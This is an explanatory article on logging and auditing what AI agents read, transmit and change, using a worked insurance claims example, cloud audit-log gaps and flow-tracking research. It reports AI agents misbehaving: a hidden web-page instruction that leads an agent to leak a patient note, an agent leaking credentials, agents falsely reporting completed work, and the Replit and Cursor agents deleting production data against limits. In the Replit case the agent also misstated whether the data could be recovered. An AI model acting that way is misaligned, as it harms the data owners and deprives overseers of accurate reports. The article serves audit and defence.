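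Caches cause a similar problem over shorter periods. A cache keeps a recent result for reuse, so two runs may receive the same customer's data while the database logs only one query. AgentTrace, the logging package by AlSayyad and colleagues, can record operations on caches and on vector databases, a common type of retrieval index. But if the cache stores a result under a label such as "query 7731", the label doesn't show whose data it was. The harness should log the items in a cached result as if they had just come from the database.

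Some agents also have a memory, where they keep notes from one run to the next. In March, the claims agent might note that a policyholder disputed an earlier settlement, and in October it might read the note without opening any file. Each note therefore needs to include its source and date. Nian and colleagues cite research on agents that serve several users from shared stored information, where one user's material carried over to another with no attacker involved. An insurer that looked only at file access would miss such a transfer. *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Microsoft is extending Copilot's retention policies to cover its memory.

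Agents that operate a browser may receive screenshots. If the claims screen lists 20 customers while the agent works on one of them, the screenshot contains data about all 20. The web application can log that it sent the list, but how much of the list appears in the screenshot depends on scrolling and window size. To know what the model received, an auditor needs the screenshot or a list of the records visible in it.

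An agent may also delegate part of a job to a sub-agent. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that passes a task to a second, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent initiated the task. If the claims agent worked this way, a search of the log for its name would miss the read. The sub-agent might also open 50 files and send back one paragraph, giving the main agent information from files it never opened. The insurer should count the sub-agent's reads as part of the run and note which agent received the files and which received only the summary.

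Access through shell commands is probably the hardest to record. A single command can start a script that opens hundreds of files, and the command needn't name any of them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, describes an agent that runs with all of a developer's rights to files, the shell and the network. In this scenario, the agent reads and leaks the developer's credentials, and the log shows only a series of tool calls that look legitimate.

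Recording at the level of the operating system can show that a script opened a claim file when the harness logged only the script's name. AlSayyad and colleagues mention one such tool, AgentSight, which matches a model's prompts with events in the kernel, the part of the operating system through which programs open files. Such a tool can't always show that the file's contents reached the model, because the script may have counted the lines in the file and printed only the total.

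### What database and cloud logs add

A log written by the system that stores the data can capture some indirect reads, including those made by scripts, and can serve as an independent record. For the 214-row search, a database log with row identifiers would be the best evidence that 38 customers' data left the database.

Many organisations may not have such a log. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Data Access logs, which cover reads of customers' stored data, are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google gives the volume of data as the reason. If the insurer keeps scanned claim files in another Google service and has never turned these logs on, Google will have no Data Access entry for any read of those files.

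Even when the logs are on, Google doesn't log reads of resources that anyone can open without logging in, or that any logged-in account can open. Google says this helps protect the identities of the people who use them, which is sensible for a public website. But if an employee made a folder of claim files public by mistake, the logs wouldn't show who had read it.

Administrators can also exempt particular accounts from logging. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* gives the example of a company that exempts its internal testing accounts from logging of certain operations. An insurer might exempt an agent's account because it produces so many entries, but it would then lose the independent record of what that agent read. Before treating an empty log as evidence that an agent read nothing, an auditor should check which logs were on and which accounts were exempt during that period.

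BigQuery's logs help show whether an agent received data or only requested it, because Google Cloud's *BigQuery audit logs overview* lists submitting a query and fetching its results as separate methods. An entry for fetching results is better evidence that data left the database than an entry for the query alone.

Database and cloud logs usually identify an account, so if the claims agent shares an account with a nightly reporting program, the insurer needs another record to tell the two apart. These logs also can't show that the harness later cut 20 of the 50 rows.

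### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

A large provider's audit log can omit reads even when it is switched on. When someone uses Copilot, Microsoft 365's audit log normally lists the files that Copilot read on their behalf. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio was testing software that relied on this log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned information from it without the file appearing in the log. He describes the fault in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. In these cases, an investigator could see that an employee had used Copilot but not that Copilot had opened, say, a file of salaries.

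Korman found that this happened by chance and that a user could also cause it deliberately. He reported it to Microsoft on 4 July, and Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. By his account, Microsoft rated the fault "important" but declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that customers didn't need to do anything to receive the fix, and its later reason was that the fault wasn't "critical". On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had presented the same logging problem at the Black Hat security conference a year earlier, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

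Microsoft had a point about the fix, since customers can't patch a cloud service themselves. But customers who relied on the old records still needed to stop treating them as complete. Korman mentions organisations subject to HIPAA, the American law on health information, as one group that might depend on the log.

Korman's account gives no rate for the Copilot fault, so an auditor can't calculate how likely the log is to have missed an access, which they could do if the log sampled events randomly at a known rate. For Copilot use before 18 August 2025, a file's presence in the log is good evidence that Copilot read it, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that it didn't.

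*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a check made a few days after the fix, in which the audit record listed the files that Copilot had reviewed. The check used a single prompt, so it suggests that the known fault was fixed but can't show that audit records now include every read.

According to Microsoft's documentation, audit records can give the identifier, location, name, type and sensitivity label of each resource that Copilot accessed. They can also give the action (such as read or modify), whether it succeeded, and details of any policy that blocked or restricted it. These fields cover the resource, operation, data class and outcome fairly well. The common properties that Microsoft lists don't include the version of a file, the passage that Copilot read or the people concerned. If somebody edited a claim file after Copilot opened it, the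 audit record alone couldn't show whether the file had contained the neighbour's number at the time.

The record gives ID numbers for the user's prompt and Copilot's reply, but not their text. Microsoft provides a separate interface for exporting the messages, which requires its own permissions and may require an extra licence. An investigator who uses Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, may see the user, the time, the application and the files but no prompt. This happens either because the text never reached Purview or because the investigator lacks permission to read it (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*).

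Defaults also depend on who made the assistant. Microsoft includes its own Copilots in standard auditing, but a customer has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing to log the use of other companies' AI applications. Microsoft keeps those logs for 180 days.

More complete access records can create legal work. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros reports a concern from the law firm Redgrave that, if records show Copilot opening certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant. This could apply even to files that Copilot opened only briefly while searching. An organisation would then want to know which of the opened files Copilot used in its answer, and the list of accessed files doesn't show that.

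A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that tests beginning in August 2025 found no log entries for four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft had documented as logged: changing an agent's authentication, changing its logging settings, sharing it and publishing it. All four appeared when Datadog tested again in October, but in later tests the entries for authentication and logging settings appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

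Datadog also notes that Copilot's interaction entry requires a signed-in user, so anonymous use of an agent leaves no such entry. These administrative changes can determine which reads the log shows, even though they aren't reads of customer data themselves. If somebody turned off an agent's conversation log for a week and the change wasn't recorded, an auditor who found no conversations from that week could easily conclude that nobody had used the agent.

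## What must the record hold to show what the agent transmitted, and to whom?

To find out whether the repair firm has her telephone number, the neighbour needs a record of what the agent sent and where. Even a perfect access record isn't enough, because it covers only what the agent received.

Later in the claims run, after the model has received the rows about 24 customers, the agent emails the repair firm a summary of earlier leaks nearby, in case they share a cause. The summary names 12 customers and includes the neighbour's phone number so that the firm can arrange to see her flat. The agent then sends the same summary to a second firm, which dries out buildings, but this email bounces.

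### Where the boundary lies

Someone has to define the boundary before anyone can count transmissions, because the harness may use the same email function to message a colleague or a stranger.

| Does this count as a transmission? | Boundary: the claims department | Boundary: the insurer | Boundary: the insurer and suppliers under contract to handle its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the insurer's fraud team | Yes | No | No |
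| Model call containing rows about 24 customers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email to the repair firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the model provider has such a contract and the repair firm doesn't. A regulator who asks which other companies received customer data needs the middle column. If the insurer answered from the last column, it would leave out the model provider, perhaps without meaning to mislead. Unless stated otherwise, the boundary here is the insurer as an organisation.

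The edge of the insurer's computer network is a poor guide to whether data reached someone outside the company. If staff mailboxes sit on a cloud company's servers, an email between two colleagues crosses that edge. But a contractor working in the insurer's office could receive customer data without anything crossing it.

It seems best for the entry to name the recipient and let the reader decide whether it is external. If the harness records only "external: no" for a supplier, nobody can redo the classification after the supplier's contract ends.

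### Transmissions that don't look like messages

An email is at least easy to recognise. Other calls send data out as a side effect of something else:

- If the harness resends the conversation with every model call, as Codex does, and the agent makes six model calls after its search, the rows about 24 customers leave six times.
- A web search for the policyholder's name and street gives both to the search company. If the model's provider runs the search on its own servers, the insurer's network carries only the traffic to the provider.
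- A web address can contain data, so an agent that merely opens a page may send a policy number to whoever runs the site.
- Tool arguments go to whoever operates the tool. A developer may think of an address checker as a lookup, but its operator receives the address.
- A message to another agent stays inside the insurer if the insurer runs both agents. If the repair firm runs the second one, the message is a disclosure.

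A trace can contain a span for every one of these calls without marking any as a transmission. The insurer's email span had the tool type "function", which could also describe a local calculation. *Silent Egress* (2026) used observed network traffic to show that inspecting an agent's text output can also miss leaks of sensitive information through tool calls.

Lists of risky tools can have the same gap. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for flows from "sources", which may bring in an attacker's text, to "sinks", where that text could do harm. Its sample configuration lists web search as a source but not as a sink. This suits NeuroTaint's purpose, and users can add entries, but an insurer that copied the list would overlook what its search queries disclosed. Someone at the insurer has to go through the agent's tools and record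 who receives each one's arguments.

### What an entry for one email should contain

Here is an entry for the email to the repair firm, again with invented values. It would also include the time and run identifier that every audit entry needs.

| Field | Value | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Claims agent, acting for the claims handler | The mail system may show only a shared mailbox |
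| Recipient as resolved | The repair firm's bookings mailbox | The agent may have asked for "repair firm" and left the address book to supply the rest |
| Channel | Email, through the insurer's gateway | An investigator doesn't know which other log to check |
| Payload or its fingerprint | Reference to the archived message, with a hash | Nobody can establish what the message contained |
| Data class | Contact details, claims history | A compliance officer can't test rules about particular kinds of data |
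| Source of the content | The burst-pipe file and the postcode search | Nobody can explain how 12 customers' names got into the email |
| Attempted or delivered | Handed to the gateway at 14:02:11, accepted by the firm's mail server at 14:02:13 | The tool's success covers only the first step |
| Recipient's confirmation | The mail server's acceptance reply and its reference number | "Delivered" rests on the insurer's word alone |

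Whether a person approved the email is a separate fact, which belongs with the evidence of authority.

The record must identify the actual recipients because the name in the tool call may stand for something else. A mailing list can expand to 40 people, and a web address can redirect to a different company's server. The harness often can't detect this, so the system that expands the list or handles the redirect has to report the actual recipients.

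The payload also changes on its way out. The mail tool may add a signature, an attachment or earlier messages from the thread, any of which could contain personal data that the model never wrote. The insurer should capture the message at the last point where its own systems can read it.

Storing another full copy of every email would create one more place from which the 12 names could leak. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, fingerprints computed with a secret key. Text that reviewers need, such as tool arguments, would go into a store with restricted access or encryption. If the insurer already archives its outgoing mail, the audit entry can point to the archived message.

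### Matching what left with what came in

The "source of the content" field is the hardest to fill in, because an email doesn't show where its sentences came from, and the harness can identify only the possible sources that were in the model's context at the time.

Exact copies are easy to recognise by their hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short fingerprint, and for practical purposes two different files never share one. If the agent attaches a claim file unchanged, the attachment's hash will match the stored file's, but changing even one character produces an unrelated hash. The hash of the 30 rows that reached the model therefore can't be used to recognise an email that describes some of them in sentences.

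Hashing smaller pieces helps a little. The neighbour's number would match if the software removed spaces and country codes before hashing. However, someone could recover a number that short from an unkeyed hash by trying every possibility. If the agent had instead written "the owner upstairs was away in March", no hash would connect this to the note in the claim file.

NeuroTaint attempts to catch rewritten content after the run. It uses a complete log, including prompts, reasoning traces, tool results and memory operations, and applies four checks, starting with the cheapest:

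1. When a source returns its content, NeuroTaint adds a unique marker to it. If the marker turns up in an outgoing call, some of that content almost certainly travelled with it.
2. It measures how much of the wording survives, as the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter text.
3. It converts both texts into vectors that represent their meaning and compares the directions of the vectors.
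4. It repeats this comparison with the source split into chunks, because one copied paragraph has little effect on the vector for a long page.

The first check requires the auditor's software to change what the agent reads, which an insurer might not want. A missing marker is also weak evidence, because a summary could easily omit it.

In one test scenario, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to reword a confidential patient note in "polished analyst language" and include it in its memo. The memo reports the patient's cancer and treatment without repeating the note's wording. A search for exact text finds nothing, but the comparison of meanings links the memo to the note.

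If all four checks fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the action without being copied. For example, an attacker's web page might change where an email goes without leaving a trace in the email's text. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. The model rates its own confidence, but Cai and colleagues warn that this score isn't a calibrated probability.

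The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had built across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contained a real flow. Precision was 0.921 and recall was 0.935, so NeuroTaint found about 187 of the 200 real flows and raised about 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928. FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known paths between tools, scored 0.522. The audit took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

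These are good results, but the benchmark focuses on the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find, and ordinary mail contains far fewer real flows. Suppose 10 of an insurer's 1,000 emails carry data from a restricted file. At the same error rates, NeuroTaint would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 79 of the other 990, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be false. That share would be lower if routine emails are easier to clear than the benchmark's negative cases, which they may be. I'd treat an alert as a reason to read the email, and the lack of one as fairly weak evidence that nothing leaked.

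### Following labels through a run

The harness can label data when it arrives and carry the label along, instead of comparing texts afterwards. This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *APPA* (2026) defines a label as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of permitted readers and *t* is a trust level. When data labelled *D* enters a run labelled *L*, the run's label becomes *L* ∧ *D*, which keeps only the readers in both sets and the lower of the two trust levels.

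For the claims run, leaving trust aside, the steps would be:

1. The run starts with three permitted readers: the insurer, the model provider and the repair firm.
2. The agent opens the burst-pipe file, which has the same three readers. The label doesn't change.
3. The search brings in rows about 24 other customers. Only the insurer and the model provider may read these, so the repair firm drops out.
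4. The agent tries to email the repair firm. A system that enforces labels blocks the email, and a system that only records them flags it.

This is the right result for an email that names 12 other customers. But the system would give the same result for an email that said only "Please come on Tuesday", because the label applies to the whole run and can only become narrower, which researchers call label creep.

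This is because nobody can yet calculate which inputs a model's output depends on. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), we can currently assume only that the output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that it is hard even to decide which parts of the context should have separate labels, since the model processes them as one stream.

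#### Labels in an audit entry

Chen and colleagues give an example of how labels might look in a log, using an audit entry for an agent that reads a project's configuration file. The input label is "user-intent:trusted" and the output label is "tool-output:workspace-scoped". A third line records that the output went to step 8 of the agent's plan. The entry includes the file's full path, but only a hash of its content and its size, 1,847 bytes.

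The third line links the read to the outgoing web request, which the log in their stolen-credentials scenario did not do. If each entry had such a line, an investigator could trace the read to the plan step and then to the request.

The line still shows only that the data was available to the next step, not that the agent used it. The sample also describes a read. A record of an email in the same format would contain the recipient the agent asked for, but it has no field for the resolved recipient or for delivery. Chen and colleagues say the sample is illustrative and nobody has validated it in production.

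#### Labels in a graph

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises similar information as a graph called Agent-BOM. Its nodes include external inputs, memory, the agent's context, its decisions and its actions. A "flows_to" edge connects one stage of a run to the next, and a "sends_to" edge represents content sent to another agent. Nodes and edges also have attributes such as source, target and authentication status.

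An auditor can trace backwards from the email to everything that fed into it, or forwards from a customer's row to every action it could have reached. One attribute records where a tool call's parameters came from, which would be valuable for the recipient's address as well as the content. If the repair firm's address came from the insurer's list of approved suppliers, the email looks routine, but if it came from a message the agent had just read, an attacker may have chosen the recipient.

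Li and colleagues built the graph for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and reproduced four composite attacks. In one, an add-on presented as a weather tool read local configuration data and sent it to an outside server. The graph connected the add-on to the transmission. The researchers report neither an error rate nor the method's overhead, and they knew what each attack had done before they looked for it. The method also assumes that the collection software records events accurately and in enough detail, since a framework that logs only coarse events will produce a graph with missing edges.

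#### How far labels spread, and what narrower labels cost

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured label creep in a simulation without a language model. They generated tasks made of interdependent tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and calculated the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

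With five agents and 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the arrangement of the agents made a modest difference. Compared with an ideal arrangement, in which agents communicate directly and only where the task requires it, routing everything through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to that share, and a ring added about 3. A full mesh, where every agent can contact every other, did as well as the ideal.

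Using more agents also reduced the spread, but somebody has to monitor the links between them. If every agent is linked to every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. The insurer could let one agent search other customers' claims and another write to repair firms, as long as the first didn't pass its results to the second. Even the ideal arrangement didn't eliminate creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

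Removing labels creates the opposite error, a label that is too weak. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent built on the model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the label creep, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels individual items in an agent's memory instead of whole sessions, and acknowledges that an attacker who makes sources hard to tell apart could make a label too weak. A label for the whole session avoids that risk but is nearly useless for deciding what an interactive agent may send.

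I think an audit record should keep the broad label. If a broad label blocks a live agent, the insurer can't get its work done, but in a log it only sets an upper limit on what the agent could have transmitted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a useful version of this. Its tracker collects the identifiers of every record the agent has encountered, and a checker compares the outgoing text with those records, which lets it look for paraphrases as well as copies.

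In the claims run, that list would limit the search to 24 customers, plus anyone mentioned in the burst-pipe file. The email names 12 of the 24, so the auditor can report that the repair firm received data about at least 12 of them and at most 24. To narrow the range, she would have to read the email for details that identify any of the other 12 without naming them.

### The claims run in three logs

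Suppose the insurer has none of these systems, only a trace with default settings, a mail gateway log and a network log from its firewall.

| Event | Trace | Mail gateway log | Network log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows about 24 customers go to the model provider | A model call to this provider, with times and token counts | Nothing | An encrypted connection to the provider, with times and volume |
| A summary naming 12 customers goes to the repair firm | The email tool ran without an error | Sender, recipient, time, size and the receiving server's acceptance | A connection from the gateway to the firm's mail host |
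| The second email bounces | The email tool ran without an error | Sender, recipient, time and the refusal or bounce | A connection from the gateway to the second firm's mail host |

These logs contain neither the number 24 nor the number 12. The insurer can establish the 24 from the model's input and the 12 from a copy of the email.

The trace has identical entries for an email that arrives and one that bounces. The bounce notice can come hours later, after the run has ended, so the audit store has to accept a later entry and match it to the original message by the message's identifier.

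Data may have left the insurer even if the email bounced. When a gateway delivers an email, it first sends the recipient's address to the receiving server, and it sends the text only if the server accepts the address. If the second firm's server refused the address, the 12 names never left the insurer. If it accepted the whole message and then found that the mailbox didn't exist, the names reached the firm's mail host, which counts as a transmission under the definition used here. Someone reading the gateway's log can tell the two cases apart if it includes the server's replies at each stage, but not if it gives only a status of "failed".

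Acceptance shows only that the repair firm's mail server took the message. A spam filter may have removed it afterwards, or it may have gone unread. Acceptance and a copy of the text are probably enough to answer the neighbour's question.

Encryption hides most of what she would want from the network log, including the content of the message and the part of a web address after the site's name, where an agent might have put a policy number. The log can usually still show which server the insurer's systems contacted, when, and how much data they sent. The volume can occasionally rule something out. If a connection carried 60 kilobytes, the agent didn't send a 5-megabyte scan through it. But the volume won't show whether a summary included the neighbour's number.

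Some companies route web traffic through a proxy that decrypts and inspects it. The proxy can log full addresses and content, but its log then needs as much protection as the claims database. If the agent runs on a cloud company's machines, its traffic may never pass through the insurer's firewall.

The network log is valuable mainly because the harness doesn't write it. If the trace shows 40 model calls in an hour and the firewall recorded traffic to an unfamiliar server in the same hour, somebody should find out why. That comparison is possible only while the firewall's records exist. In July 2026, Help Net Security interviewed Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue for *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. Wityak investigates incidents involving AI tools that employees use without approval. In her experience, firewall records of outbound connections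 to AI platforms are likely to be the first evidence to disappear, and are often gone before investigators arrive.

This is one investigator's experience, not a measurement. An insurer that approved its own agent should at least know which logs to save. Wityak describes such connections as often the clearest evidence of what data left and when. If the traffic is encrypted, they are much better evidence of when data left than of what it contained.

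She also says companies are often wrong about what they log. Some have told her, three days after she asked, that they couldn't find the logs or had never stored them. The insurer could check its own logs before an incident by picking a model call from two months ago and asking its network team for the matching firewall entry.

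## What must the record hold to show what the agent changed?

A logged tool call shows only that the agent requested a change. The change itself, such as an update to a claim or an account, can fail, happen twice or later disappear. The best evidence of it is therefore usually in the target, the system that the agent was trying to alter.

An agent's own report is weaker evidence than its tool calls. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a reservation site and announced that it could see the reservation details, though it hadn't taken the page snapshot it needed to see them. It then took further real actions based on the supposed booking, and its final message made the run look successful. In another case, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment.

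A reader could catch both of these from the trace. The trace helps less when the call looks right, because the same payment order can have several outcomes. In the table, the ledger is the payment system's own list of amounts paid and received.

| What the payment system does with an order | What the harness receives | What the ledger contains |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | A success code, which may only mean that the order has joined a queue | A payment, perhaps some time later |
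| Refuses it | An error | No payment |
| Completes it after the harness has stopped waiting | Nothing | A payment |
| Completes part of it, such as 9 payments in a batch of 12 | An error or a success code, depending on the software | Nine payments |
| Receives it again because the harness retried | A reply to each attempt, or only to the last | One payment or two |
| Reverses it later | The original success code and nothing more | A payment and an entry cancelling it |

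Nian and colleagues observe that current traces rarely represent retries and fallbacks as identifiable phases. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the email that went out can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get round the policy. Similarly, if the insurer's limit blocks an order for £6,000 and the agent then orders two payments of £3,000, a log of successful payments would not show the blocked order.

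A record that shows no retry is also ambiguous, because there may have been no retry or the software may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, similar to AgentTrace's start and end events. A payment order that timed out could then stay marked "outcome unknown" until somebody looked it up in the ledger.

### The fields a change entry needs

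An entry for a state change needs the fields below, in addition to the time, the run, and the people and software responsible. The values come from the claims run, and the payment is one of two that it produced.

| Field | Closing the claim | Paying the policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Target and version | Claim 4471, version 11 | Claims account |
| Value before and after, or a recoverable difference | Status open, then closed | A difference of −£1,840 |
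| Effect-setting arguments | Claim number, new status | Payee's account, amount, currency |
| Target's own transaction number | History entry 12 | P-7742 |
| Outcome | Completed | Posted at 14:05:41 |
| Whether anyone can undo it, how and until when | A handler can reopen the claim | Finance staff can reverse it while the bank still allows this |
| What later undid it | Nothing | Reversal R-0093, the next morning |

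The version number matters if someone else works on the same claim as the agent. Suppose the agent reads version 10, a handler adds a note that creates version 11, and the agent then closes the claim. The agent made its decision without the handler's note, and an auditor could see this by comparing the version the agent read with the version it changed.

Audit records often lack the value before the change because the tool call doesn't need it. If the agent sets a repair estimate to £1,840, the call contains the new figure but not the £2,100 it replaced. Recording the difference between the two versions is enough if somebody can rebuild the old version from it, and usually takes less storage than two full copies. For a deletion, the difference is everything the agent deleted, so the entry needs to point to a copy stored elsewhere.

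Effect-setting arguments determine what a call does in the world. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong arguments that had a valid format. When one reached execution, two thirds of the tasks the agent would otherwise have solved ended wrong, and agents rarely repeated the call with the correct value. A format check doesn't catch these errors, because an order to pay the wrong customer would still contain a valid account number. The paper recommends comparing the executed arguments with the original request, which the insurer could do only if it had kept both.

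The transaction number is probably the most useful field for someone outside the company. An auditor can look it up in the payment system to see what happened, without relying on the harness's description.

### Traces, change logs and snapshots

The insurer can use three sources to find out what changed. The trace connects a change to the instruction behind it, but it normally stops when the tool replies. The target's change log, such as the ledger or the claim's history, lists each change as the target made it, including reversals days later. It may identify only an account, and it rarely records why the change happened. Snapshots, which are copies of the target's state before and after the run, can reveal changes that nobody thought to log. They don't show who made the changes, and they miss any change that was made and undone between the two copies.

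Researchers who test agents often prefer to inspect the target system. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a 507-case benchmark of business tasks, including insurance claims. The test software compares the final database with the expected one, field by field, and lets the agent take any route. The faults it looks for include duplicate support tickets, ineligible refunds, wrong effective dates and unintended changes to insurance cover. An agent could cause any of these faults even if all its calls returned success.

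*Agent-Diff* (2026) defines the comparison more formally. The test software compares the state before the task, *S*₀, with the state after it, *S*₁, and calculates Δ*S* = Diff(*S*₀, *S*₁), the set of records that the agent added, deleted or updated. The task's author writes assertions about Δ*S* that specify the type of change, the table, any conditions on the fields and the number of changes expected. Under a "closed-world" rule, every change must match an assertion, except changes to fields that the author has chosen to ignore, such as timestamps.

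For the claims run, one assertion would be that claim 4471 moved from open to closed, and another that exactly one new payment of £1,840 was added. If the agent had also changed the policyholder's address, the check would fail even though nobody had written a rule about addresses. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to predict what an agent might damage.

This method is harder to use on a live system. *Agent-Diff* runs each task in an isolated copy, where the agent causes every change. In the insurer's claims database, other staff would make hundreds of changes between the two snapshots, and the insurer would need the change log to separate them from the agent's. Someone also has to specify the expected state correctly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* audited the stored answers for a set of test tasks and found that 38% of the answers it could verify contradicted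 what the task had asked for.

Rebuilding the target's state from the trace is a poor substitute for reading it directly. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses a language model to infer the state of a database from an agent's tool calls, and describes the result as a proxy. That is reasonable in a simulation, where no real database exists. An insurer has a real ledger, so it can read the contents instead of guessing them from the trace.

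### One payment order with three answers

In this version of the claims run, the claims account starts with £50,000 and has no other traffic:

1. At 14:04:50, the agent closes claim 4471, whose status moves from open to closed.
2. At 14:05:02, it orders a payment of £1,840 to the policyholder.
3. At 14:05:09, the payment system posts the payment as P-7741, but its reply gets lost.
4. At 14:05:32, the harness stops waiting and records a timeout.
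5. At 14:05:40, the harness sends the order again with a new request reference.
6. At 14:05:41, the payment system posts P-7742 and replies with a success code.
7. At 09:12 the next morning, the payment system's check for duplicates reverses P-7742.

| Source | What it contains | How many payments did the agent make? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | A timeout, then a success with the number P-7742 | One, P-7742 |
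| Ledger | P-7741 for −£1,840, P-7742 for −£1,840, and a reversal of P-7742 for +£1,840 | Two, of which P-7741 still stands |
| Balance before the run and at noon the next day | £50,000 and £48,160 | Payments totalling £1,840, in unknown number |

The payment in the trace, P-7742, is the one that the payment system reversed. The payment that still stands, P-7741, doesn't appear in the trace. Because the trace and the balance seem to agree on one payment of £1,840, a compliance officer could easily take this as confirmation. If she looked up P-7742, she might conclude that the policyholder had received nothing.

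The insurer had paid £3,680 for a claim worth £1,840, and the overpayment stood for about 19 hours. A snapshot of the balance at the end of the run would have shown £46,320 and exposed the problem. By noon the next day, the balance looked as if nothing had gone wrong, so the timing of the second snapshot can determine whether the record shows the overpayment.

The trace contains a successful update to the claim, and both the claim's history and the snapshots show that it went from open to closed. But the agent closed the claim before it ordered the payment, so the "closed" status doesn't show that anybody was paid.

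If the harness had sent the same request reference both times and the payment system had checked it, the system could have recognised the repeat and returned the number P-7741 instead of paying again. Even without that check, the shared reference would have tied both ledger entries to one order. The insurer would still have had to add the reversal to its audit record the next day, long after the run had ended, just as it has to add a late bounce notice for an email.

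### Two deleted databases

Some payment systems can reverse duplicate payments, but it is much less clear whether a deletion can be undone. In two well-known cases, the agent's statement about recovery was unreliable.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted data from a live database. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the loss covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Those figures may not be independent evidence, because they resemble the agent's count of 1,206 and "1,196+", which appears in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

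The agent said it had run the command `npm run db:push` without asking. The command runs a script by name and includes nothing about deletion. A command log would have shown that the script ran, but a reader would have needed the script and the database's own log to know what the script did.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore a database, and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin found that the rollback worked. The Stack quotes Replit's description of the feature, which covers "any database changes". Masad said that the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documentation. So the agent had deleted data, as it said, but the data could be recovered.

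Analytics India Magazine still repeated the agent's statement, reporting that the AI's "own logs" confirmed an irreversible deletion. These logs seem to have been the agent's replies in the chat, which are no better evidence than Codex's announcement that it has added a file. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

The second deletion, on 24 April 2026, left a clearer request. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it had a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company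 that hosted the database. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The command Crane published gives the operation, `volumeDelete`, and the volume's identifier. This is a much better record than `npm run db:push`, but the identifier doesn't show that the volume held production data. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

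It also called deleting a volume about the most irreversible action possible. A Railway employee said much the same in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), replying after a deletion on 13 April that volumes deleted through Railway's API, the interface that software uses, were gone immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in Railway's dashboard.

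More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data, and PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. The deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The agent was therefore wrong about the data. It was right about the API, but that may have been luck, since it wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation.

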